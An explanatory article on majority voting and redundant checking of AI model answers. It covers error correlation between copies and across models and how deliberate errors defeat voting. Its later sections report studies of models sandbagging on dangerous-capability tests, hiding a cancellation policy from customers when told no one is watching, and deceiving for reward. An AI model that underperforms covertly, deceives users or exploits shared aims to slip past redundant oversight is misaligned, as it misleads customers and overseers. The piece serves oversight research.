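# Deliberate errors by AI models and the limits of redundant oversight

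## How repeated answers and votes are meant to catch errors

People can make an AI model's answers more reliable by asking it the same question several times and accepting the most common answer. This is a form of redundancy, which here means getting the same question answered or checked several times so that correct answers can outvote a wrong one. Engineers have long used redundancy, and some proposals for supervising AI systems whose work is too large for a person to check rely heavily on it. Redundancy helps only if the answers do not all go wrong together, which is hard to ensure. Ordinary mistakes meet this condition to some degree, but deliberate errors may not meet it at all, because every run of the model can have the same reason to err on the same question.

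Language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text that produce an answer one word or word fragment (a token) at a time. For each token, the model computes a probability for every option, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens; at zero, it almost always picks the likeliest one. Each draw affects the later ones, so two runs on the same question can follow different lines of reasoning and end in different answers. Each separate run of the same trained model is a copy. Copies share the same training, unlike two accountants with different schooling and experience, so if they all receive the same question in the same words, they differ only in their random draws.

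A shopkeeper has a shoebox of 1,000 receipts and wants to know how much of the year's spending was for the business. The shopkeeper can ask five copies of a model whether a given receipt was for a business or private purchase. If four answer "business" and one answers "private", the shopkeeper accepts the majority answer, so an occasional misreading does no harm. A single copy working through the whole shoebox would probably make a mistake somewhere, so the shopkeeper asks about each receipt separately and adds up the results in a spreadsheet. Splitting a large question into small subquestions and combining their answers (the subanswers) into a final answer is called decomposition.

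### The chance that a majority errs

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting whatever result a majority of them produced. How much this helps is a matter of counting. Suppose that each of n copies gets a receipt wrong with probability p, and that the copies err independently, so that one copy's error makes another's neither more nor less likely. Then the probability that some particular k copies err while the other n − k answer correctly is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Independence is what permits the multiplication. There are C(n,k) ways of choosing which k copies err, and with two possible answers and an odd number of copies the vote goes wrong exactly when more than half of them do. So:

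P(majority wrong) = Σ C(n,k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than n/2.

If five copies are each wrong 10% of the time (n = 5, p = 0.1), the chance of exactly three errors is 10 × 0.001 × 0.81 = 0.0081. Four errors add 0.00045 and five add 0.00001, for a total of 0.00856, so the majority is wrong about 0.86% of the time. With eleven such copies, the majority would be wrong roughly 0.03% of the time.

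For three machines the formula reduces to 3p² − 2p³, the expression von Neumann used. His lectures also give a bound that holds whether or not the errors are independent. It is the sum of the three error probabilities, 3p, plus a term for faults in the vote-counting device. This bound is higher than the error rate of a single machine, so it does not guarantee that voting reduces errors. Von Neumann adopted independent malfunctions as the simplest case and called the alternative, in which malfunctions depend on one another and on the state of the network, "a good deal more realistic". Lyons and Vanderkulk, who worked out the reliability of computers with triplicated parts in 1962, also assumed that the three parts fail independently.

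The general result dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published it as a theorem about juries and assemblies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives two conditions for it. The voters must be right or wrong independently of one another, and each must have the same probability, greater than one half, of being right. If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right increases as voters are added and approaches certainty. The reason is the law of large numbers. As the group grows, the share of correct votes settles close to each voter's probability of being right, so the majority is right if that probability is above one half. If it is below one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

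The Encyclopedia's entry warns that voters who never communicate may still not be independent. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but voters who have heard the same lying witness will tend to make the same mistake, so one voter's error is evidence that others have erred too. Copies of a single model have far more in common than jurors do. If the model, the wording and the temperature are fixed, the draws are independent, since nothing passes from one run to another. But p is then the error rate on that one question, and it can be above one half. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of receipts overall. It might have a 10% chance of error on each receipt, in which case a majority vote of five reduces the error to 0.86%. Or it might be wrong every time about one receipt in ten and never about the rest, in which case the error stays at 10% however many votes are taken.

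The entry describes this as a tension between the theorem's two conditions. Holding more of the shared circumstances fixed helps make the votes independent, but it also makes one more likely to find circumstances in which the voters are usually wrong. Real models fall somewhere between the two shoeboxes, and extra votes can add little. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), five runs of Claude, a model made by Anthropic, gave the same vote for more than 99% of the voters they emulated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent votes.

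Voting nevertheless works well enough to have become routine. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) brought it into common use with language models. They had a model write out its reasoning 40 times for each question, sampling with some randomness, and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, Google's PaLM-540B got 74.4% right this way, compared with 56.5% when it gave a single answer by choosing the most likely token at each step.

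Arithmetic problems have many possible wrong answers, whereas the receipts had only one, and this helps voting catch errors. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that different correct lines of reasoning converge on one result, while faulty ones seldom agree with each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the correct answer can therefore win the vote even when a model is right only 30% of the time, if its errors are spread across many answers. The same guide puts the point of diminishing returns at about 40 samples, as one would expect if the remaining errors are on questions where the most common answer is wrong. In *HeavySkill* (2026), having a model deliberate over a set of parallel answers often worked better than simply counting them.

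### Questions split into many parts

For a single question voting is a convenience. For a question in many parts it is close to a necessity.

Interest in decomposition comes partly from research on how people might get trustworthy help with questions they can't answer themselves. *Factored Cognition*, a project of the research organisation Ought, describes a person who has 15 minutes to answer a difficult question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy may in turn have 100 assistants, and so on. The hope is that workers who each do small, mostly self-contained tasks, without ever seeing the whole problem, can together do thinking that none of them could manage alone. This arrangement is easy to build with language models. In the version that *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning* calls factored decomposition, the model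 writes a list of subquestions and then answers each in a fresh context.

Errors compound, because the shopkeeper's total is exactly right only if all 1,000 subanswers are right (leaving aside mistakes that happen to cancel). Suppose each subanswer has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. That would be respectable accuracy for a single receipt, but the chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the total has about a 99.996% chance of being wrong.

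Taking five votes on each receipt separately reduces the chance of a wrong subanswer from one in a hundred to about one in a hundred thousand, and the chance of a wrong total to about 1%.

| Votes on each subquestion | Chance that a given subanswer is wrong | Chance that at least one of 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99.996% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.03% |

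Voting requires a modest amount of extra work, 5,000 short answers instead of 1,000. But the figures in the last column hold only if there are no receipts that copies usually misread. Just one such receipt among the thousand makes the total wrong more often than not, and adding more votes on it makes the wrong subanswer more likely to win.

### A million steps without an error

The strongest demonstration of the method so far is a system called MAKER. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Advanced models that had to write out the whole solution in one go could manage five or six disks, or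 at most 63 moves, but their success rate collapsed beyond that. MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

It did so by breaking the puzzle down as far as possible, making each move a separate subquestion for gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Each copy of the model received the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the disks' current position, and had to supply the next move and the resulting position. The system then passed the position that won the vote on to the next step.

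In place of a fixed number of votes, MAKER used a rule known as first-to-ahead-by-k. It kept drawing answers to a step until one answer had k more votes than any other, with k set at 3. An easy step thus ended after three matching answers, while a contested one went on for as long as it had to. If p is again the chance that a vote is wrong, and one pessimistically supposes that all wrong votes go to the same rival, the correct answer wins the race with probability

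1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ).

The model made errors in about one in a thousand answers of ordinary length. At that rate, requiring a lead of two votes gives each step roughly a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, so a task of a million steps would probably fail. A lead of three lowers the chance to about one in a billion per step and one in a thousand for the entire task. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so Meyerson and colleagues expect the method to work for tasks far longer than a million steps.

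MAKER also discarded suspect answers before counting them. It rejected any answer longer than 750 tokens and any answer in the wrong format, whereas an earlier version had tried to repair the formatting. The reasoning was that an answer that rambles or breaks the format comes from a run that has already gone wrong. Length was a good warning sign, since answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. Such answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it did reduce the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

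Meyerson and colleagues assumed that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, which they thought reasonable because the steps are so alike. When they checked this with two separate runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, the runs had no errors in common. This is encouraging, but at one error per thousand steps, each run would contain only about ten errors, so the check could reveal a heavy overlap and would probably miss a slight one. Errors did overlap in the full run. If the assumption held exactly, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two steps in the whole puzzle, but the number was much higher when long answers were allowed.

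Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. Some copies misread which disk was on top of a peg and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. They happened to write the resulting position in two different ways, and because MAKER counts answers as agreeing only if they are identical, the votes for this mistake were split between two answers. The correct answer won, and later samples also favoured it. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes MAKER's voting as "stochastic redundancy", an apt term because the protection comes from chance differences between runs.

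A few months later, *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) showed that the result owed much to the choice of puzzle. It used the same decomposition and the same lead of three votes, but no filter for suspect answers, on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of coloured pieces have to change places. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any step. In Checkers Jumping it was nearly perfect on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few, usually because it dropped a piece when copying out a long row of the same colour. Voting succeeded in 76% of attempts with 11 pieces a side (143 moves), but in only 16% with 12 a side (168 moves). Pushkin and Abbé judge that extra votes would not have helped, because the copies kept settling on the same wrong answer, and they doubt that a filter like MAKER's would catch errors the model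 makes with confidence. Success with 12 a side rose to 56% when the copies also had to predict several moves ahead and the vote pooled predictions made from different starting positions.

MAKER also achieved less than a million correct answers might suggest, because the prompt supplied the strategy and the model only had to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues nonetheless argue that the method benefits safety, because running several narrowly focused agents independently on each step reduces their ability to collude. The misread pegs and dropped checkers were, as far as anyone can tell, honest errors, made by a model that was trying to answer correctly. A deliberate error comes from a model that could have answered correctly but erred to serve an aim of its own. Unlike a chance mistake, that aim may be common to every copy of the model.

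## How often honest errors coincide

Honest answerers still make errors on the same questions, and how often they do so is the baseline for judging deliberate error. Software engineers met this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several programmers independently write versions of the same program, all the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. The method assumes that the versions fail independently.

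*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, all 27 ran on the same million inputs, with a heavily tested 28th program supplying the correct outputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight versions failed. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, there would have been joint failures on only about 126 inputs.

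The shared faults turned up at both universities, so the joint failures did not come from one university's teaching. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because the computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Other faults had no apparent connection and were in different parts of the programs, but the same inputs triggered them.

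Voting still made failures much rarer. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson put the average failure rate at 0.07% for a single version and 0.004% for a vote among three, about seventeen times lower. If the versions had failed independently, the rate for three would have been roughly 0.0001%. Critics blamed the shared failures on a casual programming process, but a NASA study with 20 versions and a stricter process also rejected independence. The programs in both studies were small, and Knight and Leveson claimed the result only for the problem they had set. N-version programming was too expensive to spread far beyond safety-critical systems. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

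### Correlation and the effective number of votes

To compare such results one needs a measure of how far errors coincide. Give two answerers the same long list of questions and write 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. Their error correlation, r, is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two lists. If both have the error rate p, then

P(both wrong) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

If two answerers are each wrong with probability p and the correlation r between their errors is 0, both are wrong with probability p². At r = 1 that probability is p, so whenever one is wrong the other is too. If each is wrong 10% of the time, a correlation of 0.4 raises the chance of a joint error from 1% to 4.6%. When one is wrong, the other then has a 46% chance of being wrong as well.

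The same r shows how much a larger panel is worth. Consider the share of n answerers that err on a question. If they err independently, this share has variance p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks as the panel grows. If every pair has correlation r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, because each answerer's errors now tend to accompany those of the n − 1 others. A smaller panel of independent answerers would have the same variance, and its size is the effective number of votes:

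effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured an average correlation of r = 0.39, so its nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8r) ≈ 2.18 votes, only slightly more than the 1.96 that five judges supplied. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.6 votes (1/r).

The judges, nine models from seven developers, had to say whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for a simulated panel with the same error patterns but independent votes. The annotators' majority answer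 may be open to dispute on some of the 51 pairs. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the panel was also worth only two independent votes on a different task, picking the better of two responses.

### Why a large committee keeps an error floor

The effective number of votes describes how much the vote share varies. It does not give the majority's error rate, for which one needs some model of how the errors arise. A common choice is the one-factor committee model, which Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, apply to language models. For each question, every committee member has a hidden score

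√ρ·W + √(1 − ρ)·ε,

and errs if the score exceeds a cutoff c. W and ε are random draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). All members have the same W for a given question, so W stands for whatever makes the question treacherous to everyone, while each member has an ε of its own. The cutoff fixes the error rate, and c = 1.28 corresponds to 10%. The number ρ is the latent correlation, meaning the correlation between the hidden scores. It runs higher than r: with a 10% error rate, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an r of about 0.32.

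In a small committee a lucky set of individual draws can rescue the vote on a treacherous question. In a very large one the luck averages out. The majority then errs on exactly those questions where W is high enough to give each member more than an even chance of error, which happens when √ρ·W exceeds c. As the committee grows, its error rate therefore approaches

Φ(−c/√ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. For members who are each wrong 10% of the time, the floor is as follows.

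| Latent correlation | Error rate of an unlimited committee |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% |
| 0.4 | 2.1% |
| 0.6 | 4.9% |
| 0.8 | 7.6% |
| 1 | 10% |

Moderate correlation leaves room for a useful reduction, but the error rate never reaches zero unless the errors are fully independent.

### Copies of one model

For copies of one model, the correlation r depends on how much the model's chance of error varies from question to question. Let q be the model's chance of error on a particular question and p the average of q over all questions. Two copies are both wrong on that question with probability q², and the average of q² is p² plus the variance of q, so r = Var(q) / (p(1 − p)). For the shopkeeper's receipts, r is 0 if the model is equally likely to misread each one, and 1 if it always misreads some and never misreads the others.

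Real models come close to the second case when they give short verdicts. Li and Hai had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, arithmetic solutions, pieces of code and answers that might be popular misconceptions. Each model judged every item once at temperature zero and three more times at 0.7, for a total of 174,384 votes. The median latent correlation was 1.00 between runs of the same model (the mean was 0.84) and about 0.6 between open models from different families. Taking the majority of three runs of the same model made almost no difference. A bare verdict leaves little room for random variation, which may partly explain why voting helps so much less here than on the long arithmetic solutions that Wang and colleagues studied.

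Sampling more answers from a model, or sampling them more randomly, does not solve this. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) drew 25 answers per question from each of five open models, using two-option questions about common sense, facts, expert knowledge and future events. None of five ways of combining the answers consistently beat a single answer. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

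Better models share fewer errors in absolute terms. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) measured how much this helps, using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. In the variant tested, each player secretly followed one of two conventions for interpreting hints. Models read a transcript of the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred which convention each player was using. A team can often survive one misreading because another teammate can step in, so the dangerous case is when all three observers of a player are wrong. If copies of a model erred independently, the rate of this would be the single-copy error rate cubed. The figures below are for players who had received a hint, which was the only evidence about their convention.

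| Model | One copy wrong | All three copies wrong | All three wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.4% | 15.8% | 3.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% |

The error rate of a single copy fell by almost two thirds from the weakest model to the strongest, but the rate of triple errors fell by less than half. The errors that the better models avoided were mostly ones on which copies disagree. When one copy of GPT-5.4-mini misread a player, three other copies all misread the same player 41% of the time, compared with 78% for Opus 5.5. Letting Opus 5.5 reason at its maximum setting used thirteen times as many tokens but changed neither its accuracy nor the overlap in errors.

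The experiment used only one task, with two possible answers; on a task with many possible answers, the wrong ones could differ from one another. Still, it shows that accuracy alone can be a poor predictor of how much redundancy helps. Opus 5.5 is wrong 11.5% of the time, and cubing that rate, as if errors were independent, would underestimate the frequency of triple errors by a factor of about sixty.

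### Different models

When two language models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, though one might hope that models trained separately by different developers would make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey, examined more than 350 models. It measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models and some 14,000 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

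These percentages measure how often two models agree on a wrong answer, whereas r measures only whether they miss the same questions. Both kinds of overlap harm a vote, because a correct minority can win only if the wrong answers are split among different options, and the Kim survey suggests that they are split much less than chance would predict. Pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on errors more often. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed on errors more often, even after allowing for company and architecture.

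Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so raw agreement says little. Their measure subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show and divides by the most that could remain:

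similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Different wrong answers count as disagreement. By this measure, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike.

The similarity also distorted grading. A grader with the same misconception as the model it grades cannot identify the resulting errors. Nine models graded free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key, and the marks a model received had an average correlation of 0.84 with its similarity to the grader. Some correlation is expected because accurate models resemble accurate graders, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after accounting for accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was better.

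Recent studies have measured how much r falls when the models come from different developers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports an average r of 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between providers on a mixture of fairly easy benchmarks. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), pairs of open models judged the same true and false claims, and a simple classifier read their verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered r from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly. A sizeable drop in r can have so little effect because the independent term in the formula for joint errors, p², does not depend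 on r, and a partner from another family may be wrong more often.

Average correlation has a further weakness that appears only in large groups, where it can underestimate how often every model fails on the same problem. Chen ran 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, or 5.2%, with a margin of error from about 3% to 8%. The one-factor model, fitted to the correlations between pairs, predicted 2.1%, and a version that gave every pair its own correlation predicted 2.3%. Both allow for heavy correlation, but their predictions were less than half the observed rate.

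Chen also proves that for three or more models, the pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all of them fail. A handful of questions that every model gets wrong adds only a little to each pair's correlation, but it can account for nearly all the cases in which the whole group is wrong. MATH-500 is now easy for the strongest models, so the 17 problems that all 67 models missed may reflect faulty answer keys or an automatic grader that rejects unusual notation. But Chen found a similar excess of total failures on programming tasks, where running the code determines whether an answer is correct.

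### Where voting still helps

Voting still has value. It worked for the student programs, Wang and colleagues' arithmetic problems and MAKER because the right answer was usually the most common one, and most of the errors it removed were slips that would not recur in another attempt.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues instead attribute the success in mathematics to a checker, which can filter out wrong answers. A checker helps, but Wang and colleagues gained 18 points without one, by counting alone. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' mathematics data also show the limit of counting. Wrong answers scatter on some problems, but they often coincide on problems where the most common answer is wrong. On those problems, a single wrong answer accounted for 65% to 87% of all wrong answers on one benchmark and 20% to 63% on a harder one.

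A panel is also a reasonable choice for someone who does not know which model is best. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% correct, and their majority reached 72%. But the best single judge did as well as the panel, and on another set of sentence pairs it beat the panel by 6.5 points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions on Colombian law, with similar results. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the majority was wrong even though at least one model had the correct answer.

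### What makes honest errors coincide

The most general reason honest errors coincide is that some questions are harder than others. This affects people too. In a data set that Beaumaster and Schrater reanalysed, three people labelling the same small photograph were all wrong 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The factor was 2.7 both for recordings of emotional speech and for forecasts of world events. In the Hanabi experiment, differences in difficulty between players accounted for most of the overlap in errors among copies. The rest was specific to each model and larger for the more accurate models. With Opus 5.5, triple errors were 1.66 times as frequent as expected from difficulty and accuracy alone. In teams that mixed four Claude models, the model-specific overlap disappeared, but the overlap due to difficulty remained.

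*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* appears to contradict this, because it attributes only about 7% of its panel's shortfall to difficulty. But the two studies define difficulty differently. The judge study counted a sentence pair as difficult if human annotators disagreed about it. The Hanabi study estimated difficulty from the models' own errors, so a question counts as difficult if most models get it wrong, even if they do so because they all learned the same false belief from the same web pages. Both results make sense if many questions are hard for language models but not for people.

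That points to training as the second cause. Developers use similar methods and overlapping collections of text. If this produces shared errors, one would expect the higher agreement seen within companies and architectures. Direct evidence is harder to get because developers seldom disclose their data. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether models agree even when knowledge can't help them. They showed models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, a task with no right answer. Some pairs of models still agreed well beyond chance, with a coefficient of up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shared facts or misconceptions about the world cannot explain this agreement, but shared habits can, such as a preference for certain letters or positions. The Hanabi copies had a habit of this kind. When a player had received no hint and so had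 no basis for choosing, most copies of every model named the convention that came first in the instructions.

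## Why deliberate errors coincide

Honest errors overlap by accident, because of difficulty, shared training and shared habits, but deliberate errors overlap for a different reason. Suppose a model reads a shopkeeper's receipts almost perfectly, but training has also left it with its own aim of keeping people paying for a certain software company's products. One receipt is for that company's photo-storage service, and the shopkeeper has written "family photos" on it. If it counts as a business expense, the service will look cheaper after tax and the shopkeeper will be more likely to renew it. The model answers "business". To be safe, the shopkeeper asks four more copies of the model, and they all give the same answer.

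The receipt was easy to read, so difficulty cannot explain the five wrong answers, and chance is very unlikely to produce five errors in a row. An honest error depends on how hard the question is for the model and on random draws, whereas a deliberate error depends on the model's judgment of whether a wrong answer would serve its aim and whether anyone is likely to notice. The model computes that judgment from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the text in front of it. All five copies have the same weights and text, so whatever favours a wrong answer in one copy favours it in the others, and they err on the same receipt without communicating. They also tend to give the same wrong answer, because an answer that serves the aim in one copy serves it in all of them.

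A strategically deceptive model generally behaves well but chooses when to mislead its overseers. When it does, its chance of error can jump from almost zero to almost one, even on a trivial question. Extra votes then cannot help, just as they cannot help with the receipts that a model always misreads.

How closely the copies agree on a judgment depends on when they form it. Until the software draws the first token, they are all in the same state. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, demonstrated this with a guessing game. Two open models had to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had an identical transcript, so no run could contain a choice that another lacked. When Shkolnikov later asked which option the model had picked, the answers were spread over all ten. When the transcript named the choice, the models gave it about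 99.9% of the probability. Similarly, every copy shares a decision to mislead if it follows directly from the weights and the question, but copies may differ if they decide only after a page of written reasoning, because by then they may have drawn different tokens.

### Four premises

The argument holds only if the copies share an aim, recognise when to act on it, and choose the same wrong answer, with chance playing little part in that choice. If any of these conditions fails, the vote regains some or all of its value.

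Every copy of a model has any aim that training put into the weights. But an aim that comes from text only one copy reads, such as an instruction hidden in a web page, affects only that copy, and voting still works much as intended. If one of five copies always errs deliberately and the other four err independently 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least two of the four err, which happens about 5% of the time. This is well above the 0.86% for five honest copies, but about half the error rate of a single honest copy.

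Recognition is less certain, because the model has to believe that an error would serve its aims. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Propensities Please* with Kimi K2.6, a large open model. They instructed it to aim to keep helping users, and to underperform covertly on tests of dangerous capabilities because a high score would lead its developers to modify it. The model then answered ordinary data-analysis questions with and without a note presenting them as part of such a test. It never erred on purpose without the note, but with the note it deliberately gave wrong answers to 43% of the questions it had otherwise answered correctly.

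The model's written reasoning explains most of that split. The model nearly always answered correctly in the half of runs where it doubted the note, and nearly always erred in the 42% where it accepted the note. Haroen and colleagues then trained the model on invented documents that made the test and its consequences credible, and the rate of deliberate errors rose to 96%.

The experiment used one run per question, so it did not directly measure whether copies err on the same questions. Two runs that each err on 96% of the questions must both err on at least 92% of them, but at 43%, they could err on the same questions or on entirely different ones.

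Another of their experiments comes closer to a vote, because it ran a single prompt 100 times. Kimi K2.6 played a sales assistant trying to sell subscriptions, and a customer asked about drawbacks. According to a notice in the prompt, nobody was checking the conversation, but the model withheld an unfavourable cancellation policy in only 11 runs. After training on documents that supported the notice, it did so in 90. If five copies had voted on whether there was anything to disclose, the majority would have misled the customer about 1% of the time before the training and 99% of the time after it. Voting amplifies whatever most copies do, so a moderate change in how often each copy deceives can make a panel that rarely misled customers do so almost every time.

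Agreement on the wrong answer is automatic when there are only two answers. With more, deliberate errors may scatter. Let d be the share of copies that err on an occasion, and suppose that they spread evenly over m wrong answers while the rest answer correctly. The correct answer then gets more votes than any other as long as

1 − d > d/m, which means d < m/(m + 1).

If only one wrong answer is possible, the correct answer wins the vote as long as fewer than half of the copies err. If errors are spread evenly over three wrong answers, the limit is three quarters, and with nine it is nine tenths. If every copy errs, the correct answer gets no votes, but votes scattered across the wrong answers would at least be a visible warning. MAKER, for example, would keep drawing answers for a long time before any of them gained the required lead.

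Weak models' deliberate errors do scatter. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) instructed three small models to underperform on ten-option exam questions. Two barely complied. The third, Llama-3-8B, fell from 38.0% to 21.7% correct, largely by favouring the fifth option whatever it contained. When Cacioli reordered the options so that the fifth was correct, the model's accuracy on those questions rose to 72%. Across five answers drawn per question, the most common answer made up only 47% on average. A more capable model could work out the correct answer and avoid it. It would often have an obvious substitute, because many questions have one wrong answer that is more plausible, or more useful to the model's aim, than the others.

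The evidence is mixed on how much chance makes copies of a model behave differently. It seems to matter little in ordinary short choices. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Llama was less consistent than Claude but still voted the same way in all five runs for 84% to 90% of the voters. Using five runs instead of one also did not serve the worst-represented group of voters any better. On long and difficult tasks, however, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that larger models are often no more consistent in their errors than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Errors became much less consistent when a model happened to reason for longer than usual. A deception that depends on a long chain of reasoning may therefore differ between copies more than the argument assumes.

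Haroen and colleagues also tested a model whose aim had been trained into its weights. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to seek reward. In the sales setting, this model misled customers in fewer than 1% of runs when it expected a check for honesty. When the prompt ruled out a check and further training had made that claim credible, it misled them in 33%. Even when the model accepted that there would be no check, it was dishonest in only about half of runs. If each copy independently deceives a third of the time, a majority vote of five is wrong about 20% of the time, and a much larger vote is almost never wrong. The 33% is an average over several scenarios and training runs, so the rate on a single prompt may have been higher or lower, but copies with the same aim clearly do not always make the same decision.

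### The floor under the vote

When all four premises hold, the mathematics is simple. On a fraction q of questions, every copy errs deliberately and gives the same wrong answer. (The letter q stood earlier for the chance of error on one particular question; from here on it is the frequency of these occasions.) On all other questions, each copy errs independently with probability p. Let e(n) be the chance that a majority of n independent copies is wrong, as given by the binomial formula. Then

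vote error = q + (1 − q)·e(n).

Adding copies shrinks only the second term towards zero, so the error rate never falls below q. The table uses p = 10% and q = 1%, so the copies err deliberately on one question in a hundred.

| Copies | Vote error, honest copies | Vote error, q = 1% | Share of wrong votes that are deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 9% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 1.8% | 54% |
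| 11 | 0.03% | 1.03% | 97% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 1.0001% | 99.99% |

Deliberate errors add only slightly to a single copy's already mediocre error rate. With eleven copies, they are almost the only errors left, because redundancy removes accidental errors but not those that serve the model's aim.

The copies do not have to be perfectly consistent for this to happen. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) covers the more general case where a shared failure raises each voter's error rate without making error certain. If nine voters each err 20% of the time in normal conditions, the majority is wrong 1.96% of the time without shared failures. When shared failures affect 10% of cases, the majority is wrong 11.57% of the time if each voter's error rate during a failure is 80%, and 11.75% if it is 90%. Both figures are close to the 11.76%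 given by the formula above, which assumes a rate of 100%.

The floor arises when the error rate on the shared occasions exceeds one half, as in the one-factor committee model. A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) extends this condition to shared causes in general, for questions with two answers. The floor is thus the frequency of joint failures, cases in which enough copies err in the same way to carry the vote.

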